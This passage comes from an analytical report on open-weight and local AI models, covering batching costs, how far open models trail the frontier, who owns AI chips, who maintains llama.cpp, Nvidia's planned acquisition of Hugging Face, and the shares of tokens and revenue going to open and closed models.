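A data center that serves a hundred people at once can read each model weight once and use it for all hundred requests. This technique, called batching, explains most of the cost difference between running a model on a rack of chips and running it on a laptop.

Epoch modeled a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an earlier open model from Moonshot AI with a trillion weights. At 4 bits each, the weights fill 500 gigabytes, and the rack's memory can deliver 576,000 gigabytes a second. To write 1,000 tokens for every user, the rack spends 868 milliseconds reading the weights, plus about half a millisecond per user reading KV caches. By that formula, the job takes about 0.92 seconds for 100 users and 1.3 seconds for 870. Serving the larger group produces 8.7 times as many tokens in 42% more time, which cuts the cost per token by more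 than four-fifths.

In Epoch's theoretical model, the gain stops at about 870 users. After that, calculation becomes the bottleneck, and each extra user slows down the others. With longer inputs of 25,000 tokens, the limit is about 130 users. Epoch then adjusted its theory to match 111 test runs and concluded that a rack generates about 400,000 tokens a second with short requests. Matching that would take 20,000 laptops like the journalist's, each running an AI model with about an eightieth as many weights.

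Batching therefore favors any host with enough customers to fill a rack, but it gives a host with a thousand full racks no further advantage over a host with one. A full rack could generate about 35 billion tokens a day, or 100,000 tokens each for 350,000 people. A large city or a group of universities could therefore get most of the saving while being far smaller than Google, but it would have to persuade people to use the same model and to spread their use over the day.

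### Models that store more than they read

Many recent models have a design called mixture of experts. It divides most of the weights into groups, the experts, and a small part of the model chooses a few of them for each token. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 picks 16 of 896 experts for each token and so uses only 104 billion weights at a time. At 4 bits, the machine reads about 52 gigabytes per token. But the next token may need different experts, so all 2.8 trillion weights have to be within reach, and they take 1.4 terabytes. (The download is a little bigger, partly because the 4-bit format stores scaling factors along with the weights.)

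If K3 fit into memory as fast as the RTX 4090's, it could write up to 19 tokens a second, which is quite usable. Holding its weights would take 44 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each, and the KV cache would need more memory. A user could instead keep the weights on a solid-state drive and read them as needed, but at 10 gigabytes a second, each token would take about five seconds and a 1,000-token answer nearly an hour and a half.

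The same design helps home users a lot when the whole model is small. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 35 billion weights and uses 3 billion per token. At 4 bits per weight, it needs about 17.5 gigabytes of memory but reads only 1.5 gigabytes per token, so a laptop that reads 135 gigabytes a second can generate at most 90 tokens a second. It is bigger than the journalist's Gemma model and more than four times as fast, but she would need to buy a laptop with more memory to run it.

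### How far open models trail the frontier

From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the world's best models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, the average lag was three months.

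Epoch's test makes it easy for an open model to count as caught up. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the data, and an open model needed to score higher in only 5% of the recalculations. Requiring the open model's best estimate to be higher widens the gap to six months. By that stricter standard, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it came out in April 2026. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5's 150.0 from August 2025 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025.

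Epoch gives two more reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Closed labs also don't always release their best models, so the public frontier can lag behind the real one. Unreleased models matter more for the concentration of power than for customers choosing a model, because a lab that keeps a model for itself has the exclusive access that *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about.

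Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026, updated in September) gives a similar figure using a different method. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open-source AI, used data from METR, an evaluation group that estimates the longest task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Open models reached a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction of METR's, so the figure is not precise to a tenth of a month.

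The newest estimate of the lag is smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Ergo, a new American open model from Amazon, was 177 days behind. The top open model may be about three months behind the frontier, but a buyer who wants an American one has to accept a lag of nearly six months.

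It is hard to predict when open models will catch up with closed ones from how fast the gap has been shrinking. In June, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) jokingly extended the trend on one index and found that open models would catch up around December 3, 2026. Raschka still measured a three-month lag on that day. Doubleword, which sells inference on open models, pointed out that a single benchmark gives an incomplete picture. Mozilla's figures show the length of tasks that open models can complete doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but a few fast releases can easily skew a trend that short.

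Averages also hide differences between skills. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June, compared with six to ten months in its earlier internal tests. GLM-5.2 did about as well as a four-month-old Claude model on narrow hacking tasks, but only as well as a seven-month-old one on long simulated attacks. Open models were also about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Mozilla gives a starker example, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro found several facts scattered through a million tokens of text 89% of the time and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro did so 41% of the time.

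### The gap on one home machine

These figures describe the best open models of any size. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on a single top gaming card usually lagged by 6 to 12 months, depending on the test. The lag was about 7 months on two exams of knowledge and reasoning, 6 on a combined index, and 12 on a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

Epoch first calculated how large a model each graphics card could hold. An RTX 4090 has about 22.4 gibibytes of memory (a gibibyte is 7% larger than a gigabyte). The KV cache for a text of 8,000 tokens takes 6.6 gibibytes, and other software takes 2. That leaves room for a model of about 27 billion weights at 4 bits each. The newer RTX 5090 can hold about 40 billion. Epoch then fitted one trend line to the best models within those limits and another to the best models of any size, and measured the distance between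 the lines.

The study probably overstates what home machines can do, for two reasons. Developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, as Epoch acknowledges. Models that reason at length also often write 20,000 tokens before they finish, which raises the cache to 15 gibibytes. On an RTX 5090, that would leave room for about 25 billion weights instead of 40 billion. But the study counted only models that fit entirely in the card's own memory, and a user who accepts slower output can run a larger model by keeping part of it outside that memory.

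The estimate is also 16 months old, but Epoch's index allows a rough check. A hosted version of a Qwen model of the same size and type as the one described above, released in February 2026, scores 144.9 on the index. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025. So a model that fits on one gaming card was still short of what the frontier had reached ten months earlier, though the margin of error (roughly 141 to 151) allows for a much smaller gap. Raffel is more optimistic about the newer Qwen3.6. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, it matches Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is about seven months older. But Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its time and scored slightly lower than o3 on Epoch's index, so matching it is not quite the same as being seven months behind the frontier.

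Mozilla's September figures, which also use the Artificial Analysis index, distinguish the gap due to openness from the gap due to size. The best open model trailed the closed leader by 3 points. The best model that runs on one server trailed by 10 points, and the best that runs on a single graphics processor trailed by 23. If that processor is a data-center chip with more memory than a gaming card, the gap for home machines is larger still. The three- or four-month gap is therefore the wrong measure of what individuals can do on their own machines.

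### What a gap of months is worth

A four-month lag matters more when models improve quickly. By Mozilla's numbers, if the length of task that closed models can finish doubles every 5.5 months, a 4.4-month lag is 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models can finish tasks about 1.74 times as long as the models behind them can. If the doubling time halved, closed models could finish tasks about three times as long with the same lag.

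| Lag | Leader's advantage if task length doubles every 5.5 months | If it doubles every 2.75 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.4 months | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| 12 months | 4.5 times | 21 times |

When frontier progress speeds up, a home model that is a year behind loses much more ground than a large open model with a shorter lag. If the pace doubles, the lag has to halve to represent the same gap in capability. So if open models are reported to be "still four months behind" after the frontier has started to move faster, they have fallen further behind in capability.

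Faster progress doesn't hurt the journalist, because translation gets no harder, but it hurts someone defending a network against an attacker with the newest model, because the defense has to improve as the attacker's model does.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google has the most, with around 25% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three-quarters of its capacity is in chips it designed itself. Because chips differ in power, Epoch measures capacity in H100-equivalents. One unit is the peak rate at which a single Nvidia H100, a common data-center chip, performs 8-bit calculations.

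Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates these figures from the revenue that chipmakers report, then divides the chips among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. It counts chips when the maker delivers them, which can be months before they start running. A significant minority of the chips belongs to owners Epoch can't identify by name. The total includes only specialized AI chips, so it leaves out laptops and gaming cards.

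OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much hardware each leading lab was using in December 2025.

| Lab | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
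| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Amodei counted the frontier labs among those with the most compute, but the cloud companies own the most, and his own company rents from them. A long lease gives a lab real control over the chips while it lasts, but the owner decides whether to renew it. The labs also don't yet use most of the world's chips. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that a lot of AI computing power goes to other uses, though it thinks the top labs may take a much larger share within a few years.

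AI computing power is more concentrated by country than by company. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Smuggling makes China's figure uncertain. Epoch's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, but its range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. China can't easily make up the difference with its own chips. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

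No company comes close to the 80% share in the toy model of effective share, but a government that could command every data center on American soil would. For political concentration, the national share is therefore more worrying than any company's. The large US share also means that when a Chinese lab publishes a large model, most of the chips that could run it are in the United States.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the American share of the machines in its data at about 75% and China's at 15%. It also found that governments and academia held a smaller share than they used to. A university that wants to run the best open model now has to rent hardware from a company or compete with companies to buy it.

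The totals go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of new AI chips doubles every nine months, and in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes for Google. That is more than OpenAI's whole fleet nine months earlier. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a measure Epoch developed that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as raw calculation speed, because all three affect how good a chip is at inference.

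### Prices at home and the shortage of memory

An RTX 5090 cost under $2,500 in August 2025, according to Epoch's study of gaming cards. At the $4 per million output tokens that Moonshot charged for Kimi K2.6 in May 2026, $2,500 would buy 625 million tokens from a much larger model. A card generating 67 tokens a second for four hours a day would take about 21 months to produce as many. This comparison leaves out the card's electricity and Moonshot's charge for input tokens. GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much as K2.6, so the card could produce $2,500 worth of output at that price in about three months, though from a weaker model. For light users, privacy and control are stronger reasons to buy the card than savings.

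Buyers have also had to compete with data centers for memory. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, and the three companies that make nearly all of it (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) also make most of the ordinary memory in laptops and phones. Micron has said that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much manufacturing capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. As the three companies moved production toward memory for AI chips, memory for everything else became scarce, and prices rose steeply from late 2025. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling Crucial memory to consumers so that it could supply larger customers.

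This shortage affects local AI especially badly, because every household needs its own copy of the weights. Ten million laptops running Gemma 4 12B would use 67 million gigabytes of memory to hold copies of the same 6.7 gigabytes.

Scarcity also makes owning a local machine more valuable. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them with a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. Anthropic had already reduced customers' quotas at busy times, and in August DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla describes as the first list-price increase for an open model. Epoch expects that the largest models will increasingly go to those who can pay, while everyone else uses smaller ones. No provider can limit how much people use a working local machine they own, but such a machine can run only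 the smaller models.

### Ten million laptops against the data centers

Suppose ten million households, a number chosen only for illustration, each run a local model at 20 tokens a second for four hours a day. Each machine would generate 288,000 tokens a day, and together they would generate about 2.9 trillion.

Epoch reported in May that Google was handling 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its services, or about 104 trillion a day. That figure very likely includes the tokens Google's models read as well as those they write. If they read eight tokens for every one they write, as Epoch assumes, they write about 11.5 trillion a day, and the households' output is a quarter of that, compared with less than 3% of the 104 trillion.

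| | Tokens written per day | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten million laptops, four hours a day | 2.9 trillion | About 12 billion weights |
| Google, all services, May 2026 | Perhaps 11.5 trillion | A mixture, many of them probably small |
| One full GB200 rack | 35 billion | A trillion weights |
| All GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 | 43 trillion with very long requests, 1,700 trillion with short ones | A trillion weights |

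The third row should worry supporters of local AI. About 83 racks could generate as many tokens as the ten million laptops, and Nvidia had sold 27,000 racks of that type by the end of 2025. With requests of 25,000 tokens, the number would rise to around 280, still about 1% of those sold. The laptops' combined memory bandwidth equals that of more than 2,300 racks, but they use it inefficiently because each machine reads the whole model for one person.

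Like the toy model, the count also wrongly treats tokens from weak and strong models as equal. This matters little for email summaries, where a small model may do as well as a large one, or for the search summaries that produce many of Google's tokens, which hardly need a model with a trillion weights. But it overstates what the laptops could contribute to hard problems in mathematics or hacking.

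The laptop compares better with one person's share of those GB200 and GB300 chips. Divided equally among everyone on earth, the chips would provide each person with at most about 7 million tokens a month. The laptop generates 8.6 million in a month, which is faster than its owner can read. Its output can fall short when people leave agents running unsupervised. Epoch estimates that Meta's employees were averaging around a million output tokens each per day, and that the most generous allowance for some of Apple's engineers would buy 5 million a day from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. A laptop running around the clock would generate 1.7 million a day.

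Home machines could narrow the difference by batching their own work. A laptop running ten agents on different parts of a job reads the model's weights once for all ten, so adding agents raises its total output until it runs out of processing power or memory for their caches. Gaming cards have more spare processing power, so they would gain more. The 2.9 trillion tokens are therefore closer to what ten million people would use in conversation than to the most their machines could produce.

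## Who controls the software that local models depend on

Even a laptop with enough memory needs several pieces of software to run a model, and its owner writes almost none of them. If the journalist wants to replace Gemma 4 12B with a newer model, the new model's weights go through four steps between the developer and her screen.

### From the developer to the laptop

The developer first uploads the weights to a hub, usually Hugging Face. The hub can refuse or remove a model. In June 2022, for example, Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which its maker had trained on posts from a message board known for racism. A developer can also gate a model, so that users must accept conditions or share information about themselves before downloading it.

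Somebody then converts the weights into a file that programs on a home machine can load. Most of these programs use GGUF, a format that stores the weights together with the information needed to interpret them. Whoever converts the model often quantizes it too.

The file then needs a runtime, the program that loads and runs it. On home machines this is usually llama.cpp. Many people use it without knowing, because LM Studio and Ollama, which are easier to use, rely on it. A new model with an unusual design won't run in llama.cpp until someone adds code for it.

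Finally, the runtime operates the chip through a backend, the part of the runtime written for one kind of chip, and a driver, which usually comes from the chipmaker. Nvidia's cards use CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system, and Apple's chips use Metal. Vulkan is an open standard that works on most makers' cards. Drivers come with license terms, and in late 2017 Nvidia changed the terms for its gaming card drivers to forbid most uses in data centers, even by people who owned the cards.

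| Step | Who controls it | What a dissatisfied user can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hub | Hugging Face and the developer | Get the same file from another site or another user |
| Conversion | llama.cpp's maintainers, Hugging Face, and whoever posts the converted file | Run the conversion script at home |
| Runtime | llama.cpp's maintainers | Switch to another runtime or a modified copy |
| Driver | The chipmaker | Usually, buy a different chip |

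### Who writes llama.cpp

Lee and colleagues collected the 7,681 changes that llama.cpp's maintainers accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. They sorted the changes mainly by which files each one touched, so a single change could count as work on both a backend and a model. To determine each contributor's affiliation, they checked first for membership in the project's core team, then the email address on the change, and then the employer listed on the contributor's profile. They recorded the affiliation as unknown if none of these was reliable, and settled conflicting cases by hand.

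Individuals made about 65% of the changes in the project's first quarters and about 30% by 2026. Companies and the core team made up the difference. Individuals' share fell, but they may be doing as much work as before in a project that has grown. The classification is imperfect because people change jobs without updating their profiles.

Chipmakers' influence is easiest to see in the backends. The CUDA backend received about 800 changes, nearly twice as many as Apple's, but Nvidia's engineers wrote only a small part of it. The core team and others outside Nvidia maintain it, and the most active individual is a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology who contributes in a personal capacity. AMD and the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads have added small layers of code that replace calls to CUDA with calls to their own systems. Nvidia's rivals therefore benefit from work that volunteers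 did for Nvidia cards, but they have to design their software to resemble Nvidia's.

Nvidia's engineers made almost none of the changes to the nominally neutral Vulkan backend before late 2024, but about half of them by 2026. One of their changes added a feature that works only with Nvidia's drivers and hardware. Another contributor immediately asked whether a version for every maker's cards could follow, and one did in December 2024.

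Lee and colleagues conclude that Nvidia is steering a shared backend toward its own hardware. The counts show that Nvidia has a great deal of influence over what gets built, but not that other makers' cards run any worse as a result, since a faster code path for Nvidia cards can exist alongside the general one. Testing that would require measuring how fast AMD and Intel cards ran the same models before and after Nvidia's engineers arrived.

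The companies that make the models do little of this work. Among the 69 model families that had received at least five changes, the median number of changes made by the model's owner was zero, and owners made 6.7% of all model-related changes. Core maintainers made 34.4%, and people of unknown affiliation made 30.2%. Only seven companies contributed anything. One of them, IBM, has an engineer on the core team who looks after its Granite models. If a lab has no such engineer, both the lab and the users who want to run its model depend on other people taking an interest in that model.

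Counting code changes gives a one-line fix the same weight as a month's work and misses help that a lab gives privately, such as early access to a model. It also doesn't measure use, and llama.cpp is only one project. Lee and colleagues offer a rough check on use from downloads of llama.cpp itself. Versions labeled for Nvidia's CUDA made up 24.3% of these downloads, Apple's 8.7%, Huawei's 6.3%, AMD's 5.5% and Intel's 4.5%. They also cite an estimate that Nvidia takes 80% to 90% of the revenue from AI chips in data centers. The comparison is loose, because many people get llama.cpp inside another program, but it suggests that chipmakers with a small share of the data center market still have customers among people who run models locally.

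### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Georgi Gerganov started llama.cpp in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA models on ordinary computers. Three months later he founded a company, ggml.ai, with money from the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The money paid for the work for a while but was not a lasting income, and in February 2026 Hugging Face hired Gerganov and the core team. The code remains under the MIT license, which lets anyone copy, change or sell it.

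Hugging Face seemed a fairly neutral employer. It earns money from companies that pay for hosting and other services, so it gains from being the place where everyone looks for models. Its investors included Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel, AMD and Qualcomm, which compete with one another, and it had reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia so that no single investor would dominate. Lee and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that Hugging Face's power depended on competitors' willingness to treat it as shared infrastructure.

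In September, Nvidia agreed to buy all of Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, its largest acquisition to date. The price was about 86 times Hugging Face's annualized revenue, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (2026). Some of the money will go to Nvidia's competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, which own stakes in the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026).

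The price makes more sense given who buys Nvidia's chips. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic are developing their own chips (Fortune, 2026), while people who download open models usually run them on Nvidia's. Nvidia therefore has an interest in a widely used hub for free models, but much less interest in making those models easy to run on AMD cards.

If the purchase goes through, one company will own the main hub, employ llama.cpp's core maintainers, write about half the changes to the Vulkan backend, and control CUDA and the driver for the most popular AI chips. Microsoft and Intel together held a comparable position after the PC spread.

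In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the hub would stay open to every model builder and keep supporting other companies' clouds and chips. He also said nobody would need Nvidia's hardware to build on Hugging Face or deploy a model through it. *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (Inside the Suits, 2026), a page that tracks whether executives keep their word, lists three commitments from Nvidia's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that the platform will stay open, let people upload and download what they choose, and keep supporting other chipmakers. The promise about not needing Nvidia's hardware appears only in Huang's statements, including the one on Nvidia's blog.

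Critics worry more that Nvidia will neglect rival chips than that it will ban them. SiliconANGLE reported that some analysts and developers expect Nvidia to let support for other hardware decline until its own chips are the only practical choice. Huang's announcement doesn't rule this out, because "support" could mean that a new model runs on AMD cards the day it comes out or eight months later. The announcement also sets no end date or penalty, and it doesn't mention llama.cpp. Inside the Suits sensibly proposes checking, a year after closing, whether people can still upload, download and serve a model built for AMD or Intel chips on equal terms.

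Such promises also depend on who runs the company. After Huang left Nvidia in November 2026, Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l'IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) described uncertainty about Nvidia's strategy, since Huang had been the one defending open models. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, restated his commitment to open-source AI. Huang returned as chief executive on December 1.

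The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The questions accompany a longer investigation of how Nvidia sells chips and buys stakes in other firms. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that, as of December 4, the deal still needed regulators' clearance and Nvidia expected to close it in the first half of 2027. Regulators could approve the purchase on condition that Nvidia keeps its promises. That would give rivals something to enforce, which farmers did not have under Deere's 2023 memorandum.

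### What people download

Hugging Face's records also show whose models people choose. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) analyzed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, which gave the team access to its internal records. They counted one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. For most comparisons, they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses.

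The study measured concentration partly with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all market shares. A monopoly scores 1, and ten developers with equal shares score 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. Before late 2022, the index was high, and Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads. It fell steeply after the release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that thousands of hobbyists adapted. In 2025 it began to rise again as people moved to a few Chinese models.

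In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads of new models and American developers had 15.8%. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together accounted for 14%. More than half the downloads aren't assigned to any country. Unaffiliated users, whose countries the study doesn't identify, had 33.8%, and international or online groups had 23.8%.

Many of those groups are repackagers, which mostly convert and quantize other people's models. Three of them had over 22% of recent downloads. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, more than any company that trains models. If a repackager posts a smaller version of a Qwen model, the national figures appear to credit the repackager, so they probably understate how much people rely on Chinese labs. Repackagers have some power because users who want a model right away will take whichever versions have been posted, but anyone with a decent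 computer can compete with them.

Longpre and colleagues call downloads a proxy for use, but downloads are only a rough measure of the use of local language models. Only about a fifth of the 2025 downloads were of models that generate text. Many of the others were of models that sort images or help search engines match documents. The median downloaded model had 406 million weights, about a thirtieth as many as the journalist's model. A cloud company may also download a model once and then serve it to a million people.

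The study measures competition among the people who upload models, but it can't measure competition among hubs because all 2.2 billion downloads in its data came from Hugging Face.

### Copying the tools and keeping the weights

Delangue's answer to worried developers is that they can fork the software, which means copying its code and developing the copy separately. "Everyone can fork our open source if they're not happy about it," he said, according to SiliconANGLE. An Nvidia executive said on the same call that weights are just numbers and already run on open runtimes, such as vLLM and SGLang, which support every available chip.

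Even removing a model from the hub may do little to limit access to it. In August 2024, Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, which had been the standard source for the model. Other users posted copies almost immediately. Two of these were among the ten most downloaded new models of the following year in Longpre and colleagues' data, and together they made up 3.5% of downloads. A file on the journalist's laptop is even safer, because an old copy of llama.cpp will keep running it no matter who owns Hugging Face.

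The license lets anyone copy llama.cpp's code, but keeping a copy up to date with new models is harder. Over three years, llama.cpp's maintainers accepted about seven changes a day, and the program now handles 104 model families and 17 backends. Maintaining a copy takes people who understand the code, and Nvidia would be paying up to $1 billion to keep Hugging Face's employees.

Iwan Kawrakow, who wrote many of llama.cpp's quantization methods, has developed a fork called ik_llama.cpp since 2024, and some models run faster on it. But it focuses on CPUs and Nvidia cards, because a small team can't maintain 17 backends. A fork started to escape Nvidia's influence could therefore serve owners of rival chips worse than the original does. Such a fork would do better with a rich sponsor, as Amazon was for its fork of Elastic's search software, and AMD and Intel would have a strong reason to pay.

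Hugging Face's hub is harder to copy than any of the programs. Its value comes from the three million models it stores, the bandwidth to deliver them, and the 18 million developers who habitually look there first. Alibaba runs a large alternative called ModelScope, so a Western user who left Hugging Face might still depend on a large company.

The possibility of a fork should still deter Nvidia from doing anything flagrant, such as blocking AMD's users, because somebody would have a working copy of llama.cpp within a week. It protects users much less against slow neglect, because no single delay is bad enough to make them switch to a fork.

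Lee and colleagues suggest three remedies: a Federal Trade Commission study of how dependent local AI has become on one company's formats, public money for maintaining runtimes, and a rule that developers of models above a certain size must supply tested code for at least one backend other than CUDA. Public money looks the most useful, since ggml.ai gave up its independence because it lacked a steady income. The compatibility rule would relieve volunteers of work that large labs can easily fund, but it could also give a lab that is undecided about releasing its weights another reason not to.

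### If developers stop releasing strong models

Every step so far assumes that there is a new model to download. No license obliges a developer to release the next one, and several labs have changed their minds:

- OpenAI published the full weights of GPT-2 in 2019, kept GPT-3 closed in 2020, and did not release another open-weight language model until gpt-oss in August 2025.
- Meta released its Llama models from 2023 to 2025. Zuckerberg then wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it made open, and Meta stopped releasing its best models. In August 2026 he promised to resume with some of them.
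- Mistral, a French lab that became known for open models, kept its best one closed in February 2024. In December 2025 it released Mistral Large 3 under a permissive license.
- Alibaba kept its largest model, Qwen3-Max, closed in September 2025 while it went on releasing smaller ones. By September 2026 one of those, Qwen3.8-27B, had become the most liked model on Hugging Face, according to EconoTimes.

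Labs mostly make these reversals when doing so helps them commercially. OpenAI's came after DeepSeek's free model had drawn enormous attention in January 2025, when Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. A lab that is behind can win users and goodwill by giving its model away, but it has more to lose once it is ahead. Local users therefore always need a strong challenger that still wants attention, and a challenger that succeeds may well keep its next model closed.

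When Alibaba keeps only its giant model closed, home users lose little because a 27-billion-weight model still fits on a good gaming card. Companies and universities that could have hosted the giant model lose more.

Developers can also make a model only partly open. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with publicly available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025, and that gated models and restrictive licenses became more common. These changes don't stop people from running models at home, but they make it harder for outsiders to check what a developer trained a model to do. Being able to check this is part of the argument that openness limits power.

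If every lab stopped releasing weights for a year, open models' lag behind closed ones, which Mozilla put at 4.4 months, would grow to 16.4 months. At the same pace of progress, closed models could then finish tasks about eight times as long as open models could, up from 1.7 times. Volunteers could narrow the gap a little by training the old weights further, but open models would do much less to hold down the price of difficult work.

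Such a complete halt is unlikely while labs in several countries compete, unless governments cause it. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* reports that Nvidia has warned that restrictions on open models, or on models of Chinese origin, could hurt Hugging Face's business.

Nvidia also has the most lasting reason of any developer to keep releasing weights, because free models help it sell chips. It has put more than 500 models on Hugging Face, and Stan reports that it is in talks to take over Reflection AI, another maker of open models, or increase its stake in it. If other labs stopped releasing weights, Nvidia could keep supplying local users for years. Those users would then depend on Nvidia for the model, the hub, the runtime's maintainers and the driver.

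## Who uses open and local models, and what happened when access was cut

Open models limit a provider's power only if people use them or could switch to them. Most spending still seems to go to closed models, although by mid-2026 open models were handling most of the tokens on one large marketplace.

### Shares of tokens and money

That marketplace is OpenRouter, which lets developers send requests to many companies' models from a single account. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, used its records to compare models by usage, price and performance. Closed models handled roughly 80% of the tokens and earned 96% of the revenue, so customers paid about six times as much per token for closed models as for open ones.

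One might expect such a discount to attract more customers. Open models reach about 90% of closed models' performance when they come out and can soon close the gap, according to a summary by MIT Sloan. Nagle and Yue estimated that moving customers from closed models to open ones that were both better and cheaper would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved $24.8 billion across the market in 2025. They suggest that switching costs, brand loyalty or poor information may keep customers where they are. (Nagle also advises the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects.)

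Some buyers have a better reason to pay more for closed models. Suppose a closed model costs $1 for a task and fails 5% of the time, while an open one costs 13 cents and fails 15% of the time. If each failure takes $20 of an employee's time to fix, the average task costs $2.00 with the closed model and $3.13 with the open one. The $24.8 billion estimate accounts for such differences only to the extent that benchmarks measure what customers need. The newsletter Interconnects describes a similar division in 2026, with closed models earning money from the most valuable office work while open ones spread more slowly through the rest of the economy.

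The widely repeated figure that three providers hold 88% of American companies' API use comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm and major investor in Anthropic. (An API is the connection through which one program sends requests to another.) In *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025), Menlo surveyed about 500 American decision-makers and put the shares at 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. It calls these three numbers shares of spending but calls their total a share of usage, and the two can differ a lot. Menlo put open models' share at 11%. If that is a share of spending, and tokens from open models cost a sixth as much as tokens from closed ones, open models would have produced about 43% of the tokens.

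OpenRouter's figures have since reversed. In June 2026 Tunguz, an investor who writes about software, found that open-weight models generated 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens, counting only those he could assign to a named open or closed model. He cautions that OpenRouter "is not the whole AI economy." Its customers are developers who switch models easily, whereas a company that uses only Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic. The shares also change quickly because many developers try each new release. During 2025, open models' share rose until August and then fell.

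| Measure | Closed models | Open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenRouter tokens, Nagle and Yue | About 80% | About 20% |
| OpenRouter revenue, same study | 96% | 4% |
| US companies' API use, Menlo, late 2025 | At least 88% | 11% |
| OpenRouter tokens, Tunguz, June 2026 | 30.9% | 69.1% |

Open models can account for most tokens but a minority of revenue. If customers still paid six times as much per token for closed models as for open ones in June 2026, open models' 69.1% of tokens would have brought in about 27% of revenue.

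### Why local use hardly appears in the data

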